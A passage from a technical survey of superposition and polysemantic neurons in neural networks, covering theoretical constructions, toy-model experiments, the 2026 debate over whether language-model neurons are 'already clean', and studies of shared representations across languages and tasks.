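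Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) show in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* that closeness to the theoretical minimum of cross-talk is not evidence that training arranges features efficiently, although some researchers have taken it as such. They calculated how much cross-talk remains on average after the best linear readout, and random directions came within 0.05% of the minimum. They then examined 40 published sets of directions, of which 24 came from sparse autoencoders (networks that break a model's activations down into feature directions) and 16 were weight matrices from a language model. All 40 had more cross-talk than random directions would, exceeding the minimum by 0.6% to 20%. Autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised copy of one of the models stayed within 0.7% of the minimum. Training therefore seems to crowd some features more than others. This would fit the toy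 model, where frequent and important features get more room, but the measurement can't be used to tell which features are crowded.

### Computing takes more room than storing

The toy model only reproduces its input, but a working network also has to compute new features from old ones, such as whether a passage is in French *and* concerns a poison. If the features are 0 or 1, one neuron can compute this combination, since ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. With one neuron per pair, covering every pair of a thousand features would take 499,500 neurons.

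*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to share neurons between features. Each neuron is connected to a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two features in its subset are present. To check whether French and poison are both present, the network averages all the neurons connected to both. Some of these may fire even when the two are not both present, for example when French and chess are present and the neuron is also connected to chess. But few of the averaged neurons are connected to chess, so the error stays small as long as few features are active.

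The number of neurons then grows far more slowly than the number of pairs. It grows roughly as the square root of the number of features if the features already overlap when they reach the layer, and even more slowly if each arrives on its own input. These rates describe very large networks. Shi and colleagues calculate that, for a million features arriving separately, the leading factor in the formula alone is about 25 billion.

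Adler and Shavit (2024) proved a limit on such sharing in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. Suppose that one network design must be able, with suitable weights, to compute any list of *m*′ such pairs in any order. Each of the *m*′! possible orders needs different weights, so the weights must hold at least log₂(*m*′!) bits, or roughly *m*′ log *m*′. A layer of *n* neurons has about *n*² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, *n* must be at least on the order of √(*m*′ log *m*′).

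For a million outputs, the count comes to 18.5 million bits. Storing them in a single square matrix of 8-bit weights would take about 2.3 million weights, and therefore about 1,500 neurons. Adler and Shavit also give a construction that comes close to the limit. Their limit implies that *n* neurons can compute at most about *n*²/log *n* features. Storing features without computing them takes far fewer neurons, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

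They infer that pruning, quantisation and distillation can't shrink a model beyond a certain point without loss. This limit applies to a model that must be able to do any task in the family. A model with one particular task may need much less room, as Shi and colleagues point out, because the counting argument doesn't apply to a single function.

In 2024 Lucius Bushnaq and Jake Mendel of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, extended the approach from logical pairs to arbitrary small networks, or circuits, in the post *Circuits in Superposition*. They pack many circuits into one large network, on the condition that any given input uses only a few of them. Each neuron of a circuit has several copies in the large network, and each neuron in the large network serves many circuits. Averaging the copies recovers the right value, because two circuits rarely overlap on most of them.

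Their error calculation for networks with several layers was wrong. Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025), in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, corrected it and changed the construction. The main trouble is that active circuits leak small signals into inactive ones, which feed them back as noise in the next layer. The corrected design keeps this in check by using the flat part of the ReLU to silence neurons that serve no active circuit. If the large network has *D* neurons per layer, each circuit has *d*, and at most *z* circuits are active at once, the number of circuits that fit is of the order of

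*D*² / (*z*²*d*²)

ignoring logarithms. With 10,000 neurons per layer, circuits of 10 neurons and five active at a time, this comes to 40,000 circuits, against 1,000 if each circuit had neurons of its own. The number grows with *D*², as the number of weights does, so the weights are again what runs out.

Overlapping neurons do not, in principle, prevent removal, which weakens the claim in step 3 that nobody can change or remove an overlapping concept on its own. In the construction, the large network's weights from the second layer on are a sum with one term for each circuit. Anyone who knew the terms could delete a circuit by subtracting its term. The other terms would not change, and the remaining circuits would have slightly less noise, even though they shared neurons with the deleted one. The difficulty in a trained network is that nobody knows the terms, and training may not have produced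 such a sum.

### Does training find these solutions?

Constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but gradient descent may never reach them. For a while, it seemed to have done so in one case. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to apply the ReLU function to each of 100 inputs, most of which were zero at any one time. This is known as compressed computation, because the network has fewer neurons than functions to compute. If each neuron served only one function, the network could seemingly do no better than compute 50 of the functions perfectly and ignore the other 50. The trained network did better, so it appeared to be computing more functions than it had neurons.

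The network was probably not computing in superposition. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) traced its advantage to a side effect of the design. The network carried a copy of the inputs past the neurons along random directions that weren't quite perpendicular, so a little of each input leaked into the outputs for the others. In effect, the task became computing ReLU(*x*) + *Mx* instead of ReLU(*x*), where the matrix *M* describes the leaks. The neurons could reduce the error by dealing with the leaks instead of computing extra functions.

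Bhagat and colleagues tested this by changing *M*. With *M* set to zero, the network did no better than one that computes only half the functions. When they took a network trained with leaks and trained it further without leaks, its performance immediately fell to the same level. Larger leaks gave a larger advantage, up to a point. They didn't fully work out what the neurons were doing, which is why the title includes "probably".

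In a follow-up, *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) got the same kind of network to share its neurons after all by removing the leak and changing the loss from the square of the error to its fourth power. Under squared error, one error of 1 adds as much to the loss as a hundred errors of 0.1. Under the fourth power, it adds a hundred times as much, so ignoring a function is heavily penalized.

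With squared error as the loss, the network computed half the functions and dropped the others. With the fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 about equally well, and its loss was about a twenty-eighth of what it would have been if it had dropped half of them. Each function used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve functions. When the researchers moved the activations belonging to one input onto the neurons belonging to another, the strongest output switched to the other input in every pair they tried. This is good evidence that the pattern of neurons identifies the function. The drawback of sharing neurons was that the network's outputs were systematically too small, which limits how much each function disturbs the others.

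They got the same result with every exponent above 2 that they tried, from 2.5 to 8. Borobia and colleagues also compared the square with the fourth power in 400 small networks of various widths. Only the fourth power produced features that a linear readout could recover well.

These experiments weaken step 2a. Squared error produces overlap when a network only has to store features, but in this task it led the network to drop half its functions instead. A network with limited room either becomes less accurate on everything or drops some features altogether, and the loss helps determine which. Language models train on a different loss from those used in these experiments, so the toy results don't settle what happens in them.

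### Squeezing a network until it fails

In a toy model the researchers know the features and can count them. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, propose a measure for networks whose features are unknown. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer's activations and add up how strongly each feature it finds is active over many inputs. Feature *i* gets a share *p*ᵢ of the total. From the shares they calculate the entropy *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ, and from that the number of effective features:

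*F* = *e*^*H*

The degree of superposition is ψ = *F*/*N*, where *N* is the number of neurons. Four equally active features give *F* = 4, so ψ = 2 in a layer of two neurons. If one feature has 97% of the activity and three others have 1% each, *F* is only about 1.2.

*F* is best understood as a count of features that gives little weight to rare and weak ones. Bereska and colleagues interpret it as the smallest number of neurons that could hold the features without interference, and any ψ above 1 as lossy compression. This can't be literally true, because keeping the four features in the lopsided example at right angles would still take four dimensions. *F* also depends on the size and settings of the autoencoder, so it is more reliable for comparing networks than as an absolute number. In toy models with known features, it correlated well with the true degree of overlap (*r* = 0.94).

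The researchers applied the measure to transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on two simple tasks, reversing a sequence (so that 123 becomes 321) and sorting one. Some networks had learned the task from examples. For others, a program had translated a hand-written algorithm directly into weights. They then forced the activations through fewer and fewer dimensions, using a ReLU to filter out interference, as in the toy model.

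The translated network for reversal had 45 dimensions but only about 12 effective features, and the one for sorting had about 10. As the number of dimensions fell towards those numbers, ψ rose from about 0.3 to 1 and then stopped. Compressing the networks further reduced the number of effective features along with the dimensions, and eventually the networks failed at the task. They never packed in more effective features than they had dimensions. The networks trained from examples also levelled off at 12 and 10.

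Bereska and colleagues think the reason is probably a lack of sparsity. Reversing a sequence requires the same operations on every input, so its features are active nearly all the time and would constantly interfere with each other. This agrees with the two-feature case, where overlap is the worse choice once *p* exceeds 4/7. But the researchers did not vary how often the features were active, so the explanation is still a conjecture. They also compressed networks that were already trained, and a network trained from the start with a narrow layer might learn a different solution.

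Dropout, which restricts room in a different way, had a similar effect. It switches off random neurons during training, which pushes a network to store each feature in several places. In small networks trained on several logic puzzles at once, dropout reduced the number of effective features by up to half, and the narrowest networks lost the most. Spreading each feature over more neurons makes each neuron respond to more features, so someone who looked only at single neurons might have concluded that superposition had increased.

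## Whether trained networks really mix unrelated concepts

Superposition became a popular theory because researchers had already seen apparent examples of it in real networks. InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, has a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. According to AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons*, nobody could find anything cats and cars had in common that explained this. The neuron became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron.

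Neurons in language models looked harder to explain. In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to write short explanations for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an early language model. According to *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, the explanation captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. Many researchers attributed this to superposition and turned to sparse autoencoders to recover the features they thought the network had packed together.

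If they were right, step 2a of the argument from compression applies to trained networks as well as toy ones. There has been a loud dispute since October 2026 about whether they were right.

### The case for tidy neurons

Nick Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped produce much of the older evidence. He was one of the researchers who presented the cat-and-car neuron in 2020, and he started the OpenAI project. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, he argues that he and others misread what they saw.

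He now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron responds to V shapes. A cat's face tapers to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also fires for fox faces, V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. "Cats and cars" would not lead anyone to expect the bullet train or the inhibition. Still, Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* describes a revision of 30 October, which clarifies that the neuron does detect cats and cars and that they share the V shape. If it fires more strongly for a cat's face than for an equally pointed piece of cardboard, it is responding to more than the shape.

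The 2020 work also included a car detector whose output seemed to spread over several dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah took this to be superposition, in which the network stored "car" in a combination of neurons that later neurons could read. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of the same kind. This is a good objection to the example, because sharing neurons between features only saves room if the network can recover the features.

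His alternative is "recursive generalization". A neuron starts with one job, then takes on related jobs during training, and then jobs related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it an arbitrary mixture. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, quotes another case from the essay, in which a neuron in a large language model fired mostly on "pr" but also on encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. Decoding the addresses and translating the Bengali revealed more "pr" words.

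Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1. In the original he had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer. With architectural changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn, he found 99 to 100% of them easy to interpret, although the network was no larger and the training data were the same. A plain shortage of neurons can't explain a mess that disappears while the number of neurons stays fixed. (He describes the old late layers as overflowing, so the old design may have left them short of usable room.)

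His most interesting experiment for the argument from compression was training versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports that neurons in the small versions covered coarser concepts rather than mixing unrelated ones. For example, one neuron stood for many kinds of car, and in larger versions it split into neurons for specific cars. A network that runs short of room can therefore merge related features instead of dropping features or letting unrelated ones overlap.

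The toy model of Elhage and colleagues could hardly have revealed this. Take two features that share one dimension, as before, but point them in the same direction, so that *h* = *x*₁ + *x*₂. The network can't tell them apart, and its best guess for each is *h*/2. If only one is active, with value *x*, both guesses are wrong by *x*/2 and the squared errors add up to *x*²/2, which averages 1/6. If both are active, each guess is wrong by half the difference between the values, and the squared errors average 1/12 in total. The expected loss is

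2*p*(1 − *p*) × 1/6 + *p*² × 1/12 = *p*/3 − *p*²/4

which is exactly the loss from dropping one of the features. Merging gains nothing here because the toy loss treats every confusion between features as an error. In a real task it often makes no difference whether a car is a saloon or a hatchback, so a network loses little by storing only "car". The toy features had no such similarities for training to exploit.

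### What the percentages count

Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%.

A pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation. A neuron in a model of this kind computes two weighted sums of its inputs, *g* and *u*, and its activation is SiLU(*g*) × *u*. The SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU, so *g* works as a gate. When *g* is well below zero, the activation is close to zero whatever *u* is. When *g* is positive, the activation takes the sign of *u* and can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that the neuron then adds its activation times a fixed vector, *w*, to the model's running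 state. The positive pole therefore pushes that state along *w* and the negative pole in the opposite direction.

Counting poles makes the result look cleaner than counting neurons would. If 90% of poles had one main job and a neuron's two poles were independent, only 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and those two jobs could still be unrelated. For example, the best solution for two rare features in one dimension, *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, puts one feature on each sign. This is the simplest form of superposition, but an auditor who counted poles would record two poles with one job each. The audit can therefore show whether a single pole mixes unrelated things, but it can't rule out that the neuron as a whole does.

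The figure also depends on whether the auditor includes weak activations. Cammarata notes that neurons respond weakly to a wider range of things. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to sea voyages in general and to steam engines. He considers these related to the neuron's main concept. Among strong activations in the small samples he examined closely, he says, about 97% of cases were not arbitrary mixtures. He warns against taking any single score too seriously.

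Comparing 90% with the 1.7% of 2023 is misleading, as thezvi points out. Both the models and the tests differ. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* offers a fairer comparison. It reports that Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with newer tools and found one main meaning in about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons. Sampling error is only about four percentage points either way. But the older test required a short explanation to predict how strongly the neuron fires, whereas the newer one asked whether the neuron has one main meaning, so a neuron could easily pass the newer test and fail the older one.

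### How loose is "one job"?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. In IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he calls the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him.

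An ingenious enough observer can find something in common between almost any two things, and language models, which now do much of the looking, are very good at this. On the other hand, a human observer may lack the concept that a neuron tracks. A comment under *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the hypothetical example of a neuron that tracks entropy, a physical measure of disorder that rises when a system gets warmer and also when two separate gases mix. Someone who had never heard of entropy would call this neuron polysemantic.

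In Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) try to get around this by studying what each neuron does in the network. They trace which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then group its firings by function into "modes". They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token (a word or word fragment) through only a few of its many blocks of neurons. Most neurons had either a single mode or one with much larger effects than the others.

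The researchers also tested their descriptions by prediction. Given only a description, another model could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. In another test, they switched the neuron off and substituted activations simulated from the description. When the neuron was firing strongly, this undid 73% of the repairable damage. These results partly answer Nanda's complaint, because a vague description would predict badly. But telling a matching passage from random text is an easy test, and the researchers concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. One neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for "Tornado". Colorado has tornadoes, and the two words end in the same three letters, so judges could disagree about whether the modes are related or the pairing is an accident.

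Nanda also worries that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture even if people can make sense of some of what each neuron does. In the Hindustan Times account, a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. This matters for separation too, because a concept that exists only as a combination of neurons can't be removed by switching off one dedicated neuron.

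### Few neurons at a time

Other evidence concerns how many neurons a model uses at once. When Tigges and colleagues set all but the strongest 7.8% of activations in the selected blocks to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) similarly reports that about 100 neurons control subject-verb agreement in a model. It also reports that neurons gave as sparse an account of the model's workings as sparse autoencoder features did, which removes one reason for preferring autoencoders.

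Rare firing is much weaker evidence against mixing. A neuron that fires on 4% of tokens might respond to one topic on 2% of them and to an unrelated topic on the other 2%. In the toy model, rarity makes overlap worthwhile. To find out whether the neurons for verb agreement also support other skills, researchers have to switch them off and test those skills, as Han and colleagues did in their models.

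Sparsity figures depend on the model's size and on how its neurons are counted. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The earlier count for Goodfire's model left out a block of neurons that is always on. With that block included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or 12% if all the neurons are ranked together.

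The rising number of neurons fits Cammarata's view that larger models have narrower neurons, since it takes more narrow neurons than broad ones to describe the same word. It would fit equally well if larger models spread each concept over more neurons. Either way, someone who wants to remove a concept from a large model has more neurons to deal with.

### One neuron, two facts

Earlier audits mostly covered what makes a neuron fire. For a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap studied what a neuron adds to the model's output when it fires (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, 2026). A neuron always adds the same vector, scaled up or down, so if training had packed two unrelated concepts into that vector, the neuron would add both every time it fired. Shone and Dunlap found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they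 sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network.

Their main illustration is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. It fires on a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on a question about the author of John's Gospel, and both times it adds the name "John". An audit of inputs would probably still count it as polysemantic.

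The example supports Cammarata's reading, but it also shows that knowledge can be hard to separate even when a neuron has only one function. Two unrelated facts depend on this neuron because they share an answer, so switching it off to suppress one fact would presumably weaken the other. In Olah's terms this is composition, so adding neurons wouldn't necessarily remove the shared dependence.

Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so a single neuron rarely holds a fact on its own. The neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can read how the model arrives at the answer. Deleting only that answer is harder because each of those concepts has other uses.

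### Tidy neurons in a crowded stream

Polysemantic neurons and superposition can each occur without the other. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two, but much of the dispute treats them as the same thing.

Polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons for every feature, as the example of two rotated features showed. They could also arise by chance. Suppose random initialisation determines which of 1,000 neurons comes to represent each of 100 features. There are 4,950 pairs of features, and each pair has a one in a thousand chance of landing on the same neuron, so about five pairs will share one, even with ten neurons available per feature. Training might later separate them, but sharing a neuron adds little to the loss if the two features seldom occur together. An auditor who found such neurons could easily mistake them for signs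 of compression.

Even if each neuron responds to only one concept, there may still be superposition elsewhere in the network. In a transformer, neurons sit in blocks called MLPs. Each block reads from a running vector, the residual stream, and adds its neurons' outputs back to it. Layers pass information to each other only through this stream, which has fewer dimensions than the blocks have neurons. GPT-2 XL, for example, has 6,400 neurons in each of its 48 layers but only 1,600 dimensions in the stream.

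If Cammarata's 70% holds in every layer and each tidy neuron writes its own concept, one layer would write 4,480 concepts into 1,600 dimensions, and they couldn't all be at right angles to each other. If the neurons are that tidy, the stream is almost certainly in superposition, unless about three neurons on average write each concept. The overlap between any two concepts could still be very slight, because the Welch bound allows the largest cosine to be as small as about 0.02.

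Linda Linsefors, who worked on the constructions for packing many circuits into one network, believes that a well-trained transformer at or near full capacity has something like superposition in the residual stream but not in its MLP neurons (*I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, 2026). She thinks the stream needs compression more, and that compressing everywhere would create too much interference noise. Correcting the errors would probably take up more room than the compression saved. She also cites a Goodfire method that splits a model's weights into components. It found fewer active components in the MLPs than there are neurons, whereas superposition should produce more.

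Her view fits the toy results. Features overlapped in the networks that only had to carry them, as the stream does, but the network that had to compute functions dropped some under squared error.

Step 2a therefore probably holds for the stream but has much less support for the neurons. This affects where an engineer should intervene, because deleting a direction from the stream removes a little of every concept that overlaps with it, even unrelated ones, whereas switching off a neuron with a single job affects only what depends on that job. Separation may still be possible when neurons have several jobs, since Saha and colleagues found separate subspaces in networks whose neurons served both tasks.

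### If overlap follows similarity

If Cammarata is broadly right, concepts that share neurons mostly have something in common, which makes unrelated concepts easier to separate. Editing what a model knows about nerve agents is then unlikely to affect its Portuguese spelling, and developers have less need to worry about side effects in distant subjects.

Sharing neurons between similar concepts makes it harder to separate the ones developers care about. Nerve agents and pesticides are good candidates for a shared neuron because they are similar molecules that act on the body in similar ways. Extra neurons or a good enough decoder could separate concepts that were packed together arbitrarily, but a network that shares neurons based on similarity may never have stored nerve agents and pesticides separately. The experiments on InceptionV1 leave some hope that a larger network would help, since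 the broad car neuron split into narrower ones when there was room. A large language model might likewise have distinct neurons for pesticides and weapons where a small one has a single neuron for both, though training would still favor storing their common chemistry once.

Measuring the percentage of neurons that do one job won't show which account is right, because supporters of either account can adjust what they count as one job. A better measurement would compare pairs of concepts, independently varying how similar they are and how often they occur in the same text, since these usually go together.

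| Pair of concepts | If packing explains sharing | If similarity explains sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated and seldom together, such as nerve agents and Portuguese spelling | Often share neurons | Rarely share neurons |
| Related but seldom together, such as one idiom in two languages | Share about as often as the first pair | Often share neurons |
| Unrelated but often together, such as recipes and copyright notices | Rarely share neurons | Rarely share neurons |

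The accounts disagree most on the first row. To fill in the table, researchers would switch off the neurons that matter most for one concept and measure the damage to the other. They could do this without interpreting individual neurons.

Researchers should also train the same network several times from different random starting weights. If the network packs concepts together arbitrarily, many arrangements work about equally well, so a concept should be grouped with different concepts in each run. The groups should stay the same across runs if they reflect similarity, because similarity comes from the data, which don't change. Repeating this with networks of several widths would show whether a shortage of room produces new arbitrary groupings or only broader concepts.

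A blind test would help resolve the disagreement over "one job". Judges would see some sets of passages that make a single neuron fire and others that combine passages from two different neurons, without knowing which were which. If they found a unifying concept in the combined sets nearly as often as in the real ones, the 90% figure would reflect the judges' tendency to find concepts more than the network's structure. inneratom-ai plan a labelling study of Cammarata's figure, and these combined sets would be a useful control for it.

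## Whether compression makes related concepts share structure

If Cammarata is right that a neuron's functions are usually related, networks often store similar concepts in the same place. One possible reason, given in step 2b of the argument from compression, is that a learner with limited capacity saves space by storing only once whatever two concepts have in common. The saving is easy to calculate, but a learner must detect the common part to achieve it, and networks often fail to do so.

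### What sharing saves

Suppose a network's information about medicines takes 1,200 bits to store, of which 1,000 are general chemistry. Its information about poisons also takes 1,200 bits and includes the same 1,000. Storing the two subjects separately takes 2,400 bits. Storing the chemistry only once reduces the total to 1,420 bits: 1,000 for the chemistry, 200 for each subject's own facts, and perhaps 20 for a pointer from the second subject to the chemistry.

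The saving of 980 bits is the length of the common part minus the length of the pointer. Two subjects with only 15 bits in common would therefore take less space if stored separately. The saving also grows with the number of subjects. Eight subjects would take 9,600 bits if stored separately, but 2,740 with one copy of the chemistry and seven pointers to it.

The shared part also lets learning in one subject help the other. If the network trains on a thousand pages about each subject, it can learn the shared chemistry from all two thousand. If it keeps two copies of the chemistry, it has to learn each copy from only a thousand pages.

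### One concept in several languages

Languages are a natural test, because a translation states the same thing in different words. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, names the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they classed as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. They then replaced the features for "antonym" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym in whatever language it was using. Other swaps changed "small" to "hot", or changed the language of the answer without changing its meaning. (The synonym swap needed six times the features' normal strength, so it wasn't a gentle intervention.)

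Most of this sharing happens in the middle layers, while the first and last layers deal more with the words of a particular language. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in 12-layer models they trained on five languages. It appeared whether English made up 90% or 20% of the training text, and even in a model trained without English, but not in a four-layer model. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports that the English and French versions of a paragraph share more active features in their last sentence than in their first, probably because the model represents the subject more fully by then.

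Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, infer that a multilingual model first stores each language separately, then merges concepts across languages once it can no longer memorise everything. They followed BLOOM-560M through its training and identified the 500 neurons that best indicated each of 200 concepts in each language. By the end of training, any two languages shared about a sixth of these neurons, whereas two random sets would share less than 1%. After 10,000 training steps, activating the "earthquake" neurons identified from Spanish text made the model write about earthquakes in Spanish. After 400,000 steps, the same procedure mostly produced English text about earthquakes.

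The order of events fits their account, but they didn't test models that differed only in capacity. However, Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did, especially between languages with different alphabets. If networks shared features only because they lacked capacity, the smaller model should have shared more. But the two models may also have differed in ways other than size, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of capacity either.

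### Reused motifs in recurrent networks

*Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) provides a cleaner test. Driscoll and colleagues trained recurrent networks on up to 15 tasks, much like those Saha and colleagues used. In two of the tasks, the network receives a direction, stores it during a delay, and then responds in either the same direction or the opposite one. It stores the direction using a ring of stable states, one for each direction. The network's activity settles at a point on the ring and stays there after the stimulus ends. Driscoll and colleagues call such recurring patterns dynamical motifs.

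To test whether the two tasks used the same ring, the researchers gradually changed the network's input from one task cue to the other, in steps of 5%, and tracked the stable states. The ring persisted at every step, so they concluded that the tasks shared it. Tasks that had no computation in common used separate motifs. Switching off the group of neurons behind one motif impaired performance on the tasks that used it and had little effect on the others.

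Reuse also let networks learn new tasks with few new parameters. Driscoll and colleagues trained a network on every task except the one that combines a remembered direction with an opposite response. They then froze its connections, and the network learned the new task by training only that task's cue, which is one number per neuron and plays the role of the 20-bit pointer in the calculation above. In a network of 256 neurons, that means training 256 new numbers and leaving 65,536 recurrent connections unchanged. Earlier training on just two tasks, one with the memory motif and one with the opposite-response motif, worked about as well, but networks that lacked the opposite-response motif learned slowly or failed.

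They then trained networks nearly ten times as large, without noise, to test whether extra capacity would end the sharing. The sharing persisted, so they concluded that limited resources weren't the cause. Most of their networks were penalised for large weights and strong activity, so training still favoured economical solutions to some extent, but the motifs recurred in every design they tried. Hazelden (2026), in *Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator*, tracked how small disturbances spread through a multitask network and also found that tasks reused known motifs.

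### Eight versions of English

Networks can therefore share structure even when they have spare capacity. Howe and Wingate (2026) show in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* that networks can also fail to share structure when capacity is limited. They use "compartmentalization" to mean duplication, where a model learns the same structure separately for each form in which it appears.

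A language model reads text as a series of numbered tokens. Howe and Wingate used a vocabulary of 16,384 tokens and made a second version of English by adding 16,384 to every number. If "apple" is token 500 in the first version, it is token 16,884 in the second and 33,268 in the third. All the versions have the same grammar, facts and statistics, but they have no tokens in common, and the model starts with unrelated random values for each token. In terms of description length, the common part is all of English and the pointer is an instruction to add 16,384, so sharing saves nearly as much as it could. But the data lack the clues that real languages offer, such as names and numerals that look alike in both.

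They trained models of six sizes, from 1.1 million to about 1 billion parameters, on 131 billion tokens each. They then divided the number of steps a model needed to reach a given error with several versions by the number it needed with only one. For a model with 41.9 million parameters and eight versions, the ratio was 5.0. A model with unlimited room that shared nothing between versions should need about eight times as many steps, since each version gets an eighth of the text, so this one may have shared a little. The slowdown grew as training continued, and the final error rose with the number of versions. In a model with 14.7 million parameters, two versions reduced the average probability of the correct token by about 14%, and four by about 27%.

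The models with several versions had more parameters than the baseline because each version adds its own input and output weights. Eight versions raise the total from 14.7 million to 73.4 million. But the layers in between still have only 6.3 million parameters, and the versions compete for them. Howe and Wingate confirmed this by changing the text given to the model alongside ordinary English. Random tokens did no harm, but Russian and a second version of English each made the model worse at the original English, because the second version took up capacity much as a new language did.

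### A solution that training misses

Howe and Wingate showed in two ways that such a small network can handle several vocabularies with one set of inner layers. In the first, they gave all versions of a token the same starting values and then let training change each separately. These models learned as fast as the baseline and ended with the same error. In the second, they trained a model on one version of English, copied its input and output weights for the other versions, and continued training for 2% of the original steps. After a brief setback, it matched the baseline on up to eight versions. They call these experimental results existence proofs. A shared solution exists and training can stay in it, but training doesn't reach it from an ordinary random start.

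They also tried to encourage this by training the models on translations, in which the same passage appears twice in a row, in two different versions. The models learned to translate almost perfectly, however many versions there were. In the 14.7-million-parameter model, translations left the error on ordinary text unchanged or slightly higher until there were eight versions. The billion-parameter model behaved similarly. With eight versions, its error fell only when translations made up at least half of the training data, and with two versions translations increased it. A model can evidently learn which tokens correspond without using that information when it processes ordinary text.

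Howe and Wingate don't know why it took eight versions. One possibility is that a common code makes translation easier when there are many versions. Translating directly between two versions takes two mappings, one in each direction, while using a common code takes four, one into the code and one out of it for each version. With eight versions, direct translation takes 56 mappings and a common code takes 16. Nobody has tested this explanation.

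Weight decay, which shrinks all weights during training, lowered the threshold. When translations made up three quarters of the data, strong weight decay let the model benefit from them with six versions, but not with five. Without translations, weight decay had practically no effect. This is a problem for step 2b, because weight decay is about the closest thing in ordinary training to a penalty on storage, and by itself it produced no sharing.

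The most effective measure was to reward the model directly for representing the same passage similarly in different versions. Training pushed the middle-layer activations for each passage in one version to resemble those for the same passage in another version more than those for 31 other passages. The table gives the remaining gap to the baseline in nats, the unit of the model's prediction error.

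| Versions of English | Gap without alignment | Gap with alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 6 | about 0.37 | 0.06 |
| 8 | about 0.42 | 0.07 |

With alignment, the model was better at eight versions of English than at two. The failure with two versions can be partly fixed, since comparing each passage with 511 others closed 43% of the gap. Still, the remedy requires knowing in advance which passages mean the same thing. Most of these results also come from single training runs of small models.

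### When sharing a vocabulary is worse than isolation

Howe and Wingate then used models with separate vocabularies as a baseline on more realistic data. If a model with a common vocabulary does no better than one with separate vocabularies, it is probably not sharing much. They trained models with 87 to 620 million parameters on English and Chinese Wikipedia. On English text, the models with a common vocabulary did only slightly better than those with separate vocabularies, and both did much worse than models trained only on English. The advantage of the common vocabulary shrank during training. The larger models were trained on little text for their size, so Howe and Wingate make no claim about greater scale.

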